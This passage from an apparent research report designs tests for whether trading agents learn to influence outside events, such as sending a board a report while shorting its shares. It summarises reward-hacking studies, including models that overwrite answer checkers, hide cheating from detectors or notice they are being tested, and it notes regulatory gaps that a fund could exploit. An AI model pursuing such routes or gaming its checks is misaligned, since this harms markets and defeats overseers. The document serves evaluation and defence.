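An assessor can check these judgements by building a simulator with one known outside route and seeing whether the agent learns to use it. Suppose a simulated copper company's board votes on a mine every 21 trading days. At the start of each period, the agent can sell the company's shares short and send the board one of 20 reports. Nineteen of the reports have no effect, and one raises the chance that the board cancels the mine from 10% to 40%. As in the earlier example, that increase is worth an average of 3 a share.

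The assessor starts with a version in which every condition favours discovery, then blocks one condition at a time.

| Condition | Setting that allows discovery | Setting that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can trade and send reports | The agent can only trade |
| Discount factor, with daily decisions | 0.99, so profit at the vote keeps 81% of its value | 0.5, so it keeps about a two-millionth |
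| Exploration | The agent picks a tenth of its actions at random | The agent never experiments |
| Prior knowledge | The agent knows how directors respond to each report | Meaningless codes replace the words "board" and "report" |

Changing only one condition at a time can hide the effects of knowledge and exploration, because each can replace the other. An agent that can't explore may still use what it knows, and one without that knowledge may find the report by chance. Either result would suggest that the missing condition didn't matter, so the assessor also needs a version that blocks both.

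The test should measure how often the agent comes to use the route and how soon. For the timing, an assessor can use a definition from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a paper on reward hacking: the first training step at which at least half of the agent's attempts use the loophole. *SimHack* records the final step for any run that never reaches that level. An assessor should report those runs separately, because otherwise a run that never reached the threshold in 10,000 steps would look the same as one that reached it at step 10,000.

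### Controls and the number of runs

An agent may send the effective report for no particular reason, so the assessor needs a control in which that report has no effect on the board. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar control for coding models, training some of them in the same environment with all its vulnerabilities patched. Another control should leave the board's response intact but remove the profit from a cancellation. If the agent keeps sending the report then, it isn't doing so for the profit and hasn't discovered the route.

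Single attempts also need a check. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a model's answer as a hack only if it earns the reward while the loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone. The equivalent test for a trading agent replays the same trades, random numbers and report, but has the board ignore the report. If the profit disappears, it came from the report's influence on the board.

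The assessor should also run a scripted agent that always sends the effective report. If that agent makes no money, the route is too weak or the simulator is broken, and the assessor can't conclude anything from a learning agent's failure to use the route.

A few runs in which the agent doesn't discover the route are weak evidence of safety. If training leads an agent to the route in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no discovery in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one discovery, the assessor needs 59 runs if the true rate is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. Comparing settings also takes many runs, with about 40 per setting needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a discovery rate of 20% from one of 50%.

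The whole test takes 480 runs, 60 for each of eight settings: the open version, four versions with one condition blocked, one with both knowledge and exploration blocked, and the two controls. Deng and colleagues needed about 9,000 hours of processor time for 325 runs with small language models, or about 28 hours each. At that rate, the test would take about 13,000 hours, though a simple Q-learner would need far less.

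### The closest existing experiments

No published experiment appears to have given an agent in a simulated market a way to influence outside events and varied all four conditions. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* comes closest. It tests whether learners pursue an incentive that their designers wanted to keep hidden from them. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the total reward. But the agent has a discount factor of 0, which means it is trained to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect.

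A basic learning algorithm defected, but many of the same learners came to cooperate when population-based training selected the best performers from a large group of them. This supports the earlier warning that selecting agents by their profits can restore an incentive that a short horizon had hidden.

Q-learning also went wrong in three of five runs without any selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent couldn't observe its previous action and usually repeated it. It therefore mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and mostly defected just after defecting. As a result, it credited each action with the effects of the previous one. A trading agent that sold the same company's shares every day could make the same error, crediting today's sales with the profit from a price fall caused by last week's. Setting the discount factor to 0 is therefore an unreliable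 safeguard if the agent doesn't observe what it did before.

Discovery was easy in this test because there were only two actions, a one-step delay and no price noise. Deng and colleagues ran larger experiments that were closer to how developers train language models. They planted two loopholes in coding tasks and trained models under 33 combinations of model size, task order, learning rate and number of attempts per task. Models that cheated more often before training did not always come to rely on cheating sooner. More attempts per task made models rely on cheating sooner, and so did moving from easy tasks to hard ones.

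If trading agents behave similarly, an assessor can't predict how soon an agent will adopt a route just by counting how often it tries the route before training. Repeated runs of the same training also differed. When Deng and colleagues estimated the typical timing from five runs, they were wrong by 23.5% on average. They checked the estimate against only five other runs, so some of the error comes from the comparison itself.

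*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides evidence about prior knowledge. Its models solve arithmetic puzzles and can cheat by overwriting the program that checks their answers. Two models did this almost 100% of the time when the prompt described the loophole during training, but almost stopped in later tests where the prompt didn't mention it. They had used the loophole throughout training, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the change. They had probably learned to cheat only when the prompt mentioned the loophole.

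Tsaknaki and colleagues varied noise inside a simulated market, but their agent changed nothing outside it. Two newer simulators could be adapted to test whether an agent would discover outside influence. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) introduces an open-source model in which agents bet on an election and receive imprecise signals about its outcome. The outcome develops as a separate variable, and an assessor could let one of the agent's actions shift it. In *WolfSociety* (2026), simulated investors trade in a shared market and exchange messages, with limited attention and different levels of trust in each sender. The simulator specifies four kinds of manipulation in advance, so in its present form it can't show whether an agent would discover one itself.

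### Signs of a false negative

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* calls an incentive "revealed" if a learner would come to act on it with enough training and capacity, and "pursued" if it actually does. A test that finds no attempt to influence outside events shows only that the agent didn't pursue the incentive. In the paper's simulated news service, population-based training made learners change their users' interests more. This effect appeared only in learners that predicted clicks with over 60% accuracy, so a test of a weaker learner would have missed it.

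The agent probably had too little training if its profit is still rising at the end of the run, or if it has rarely tried the planted action. The assessor can check this by extending some runs to several times the planned length and seeing whether the agent finds the route in any of them. If an agent told about the route makes money from it but an agent that wasn't told never does, the obstacle is finding the route, not carrying it out.

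A language model may also recognise that it is being tested. Possible signs are notes that mention an evaluation, or behaviour that changes when the assessor alters only company names, dates and the format of the data. The *Countdown-Code* result suggests that small differences in wording can switch a behaviour on or off, so the assessor should use the prompt the operator will use, including any remark about how directors read the share price.

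Even a well-run test covers only the route that somebody planted. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of training-environment code during one training run, although the developers had audited the environments beforehand. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on language models, describes using a dedicated agent to look for loopholes in coding tasks. The agent found many that the developers had not seen during training. An assessor could use such an agent to search a trading simulator for unplanned routes, but neither this search nor the planted route can reveal anything about parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

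### What the rules require firms to test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out how investment firms must test trading algorithms. Before deployment or a substantial update, a firm must have methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", follows the trading venue's rules and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. It must test for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading in an environment separate from its live systems. It must also set limits in advance on positions, orders, and the number of instruments and venues.

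Once a year the firm must also validate its systems and run stress tests at twice the highest volumes of messages and trades it handled in the previous six months. The messages are instructions to place, change or cancel orders, so a cap on their number would not stop an agent from emailing a director.

The articles on testing, deployment and surveillance don't mention effects on company decisions, news or official readings. The ban on unintended behaviour is broad enough to cover a forged report, but the regulation doesn't require firms to check for one. The required surveillance system covers orders and transactions, so it might flag a well-timed short sale but not the letter behind it. Fraud law may still apply to the letter, as the Emulex case showed, but it doesn't require firms to test for this behaviour.

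The regulation also leaves a gap for agents like the large-position agent. Most of its testing duties apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution. They exclude an algorithm that only decides what to buy or sell if people then carry out its orders manually. A fund could therefore avoid most of these duties by having an agent choose positions large enough to unsettle a board and passing the orders to human dealers.

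In a non-binding supervisory briefing from February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain or modify a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This warning is sensible for an agent that learns in live markets, but the briefing gives no threshold for when small changes require a new test.

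ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, specifically addresses AI, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. Firms must still be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The briefing's guidance on order limits is more directly useful for limiting an agent's reach. ESMA expects a firm that splits a large order into small ones to apply the limit to their combined size as well as to each one. This covers only the parts of a single order, so it doesn't limit an agent's total sales over a month.

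Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined firms that trade with their own money. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, the review covered ten firms and found that most understood their obligations, but it also found weaknesses in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse. Some firms therefore still need to improve the tests the rules already require. The annual validation would suit a planted-route test, especially since ESMA wants national regulators to check how firms take AI into account there.

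### What each limit changes and what it costs

Firms can make an agent less likely to discover ways to influence outside events by limiting it, but each limit affects a different condition for discovery. Some limits have almost no effect on an agent that can infer how to influence those events. The dollar figures come from Byrd's spoofing experiment, so they measure the cost of limits in one simulated market.

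| Limit | Condition it changes | Cost in profit | Effect on an agent that infers the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer actions | Reach | High in Byrd's market: $405 a day with three actions, at least $23,644 with six | Blocks plans that need a missing action |
| Cap on total position | Reach through prices, and the size of the payoff | Up to nine-tenths if the cap cuts positions by nine-tenths | Blocks plans that depend on moving a price, but not messages |
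| No live learning | Trial and error after deployment | The agent adapts only when the firm retrains it | None |
| Shorter horizon | Credit | The agent gives up trades that pay slowly | Little, if the agent plans from written instructions |
| Penalty from a learned detector | Whether the route pays | About $20,000–22,000 a day with the penalty, $24,000–121,000 without | Discourages only what the detector recognises |

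Lowering a daily agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the return it needs after 21 trading days, on £100 spent now, from about £124 to about £914. This shorter horizon would block some slow ways of influencing events outside markets, along with a great many ordinary investments. MONA could preserve some of the agent's foresight, but only where an overseer can recognise a good long-term trade in advance.

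Detector penalties are also risky because, as Deng and colleagues warn, penalising detected cheating during training can teach a model to hide it. A detector for attempts to influence events outside markets would need to see emails, web activity and holdings together, and few examples of such behaviour exist to train it on.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* proposes context swapping as another limit. Learners rotate through separate copies of an environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. A fund could similarly rotate its agents between companies. If one agent's sales worried a board, a different agent would hold the short position when the mine was cancelled. Rotation greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in the paper's simple tests but did not work well in its simulated news service. In a fund, it would also interrupt any legitimate strategy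 that takes longer than one rotation.

For the order-book agent, a cap on its total position and a reward that excludes benchmark contracts would reduce profits little, because it makes its money from many small trades. For the large-position agent, turning off live learning is probably the limit that would reduce performance least, because it learns slowly anyway, but the firm would still have to check what it could learn in its simulator. None of these measures would restrain the tool-using agent much, because it needs limits on whom it can contact.

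Such limits may cost some profit, since Byrd's posting agent appeared to earn more when it could post. Having a person approve each message would let the tool-using agent keep its useful correspondence, and the main drawback would be the staff time required. At two minutes a message, approving 50 messages a day would take 100 minutes.
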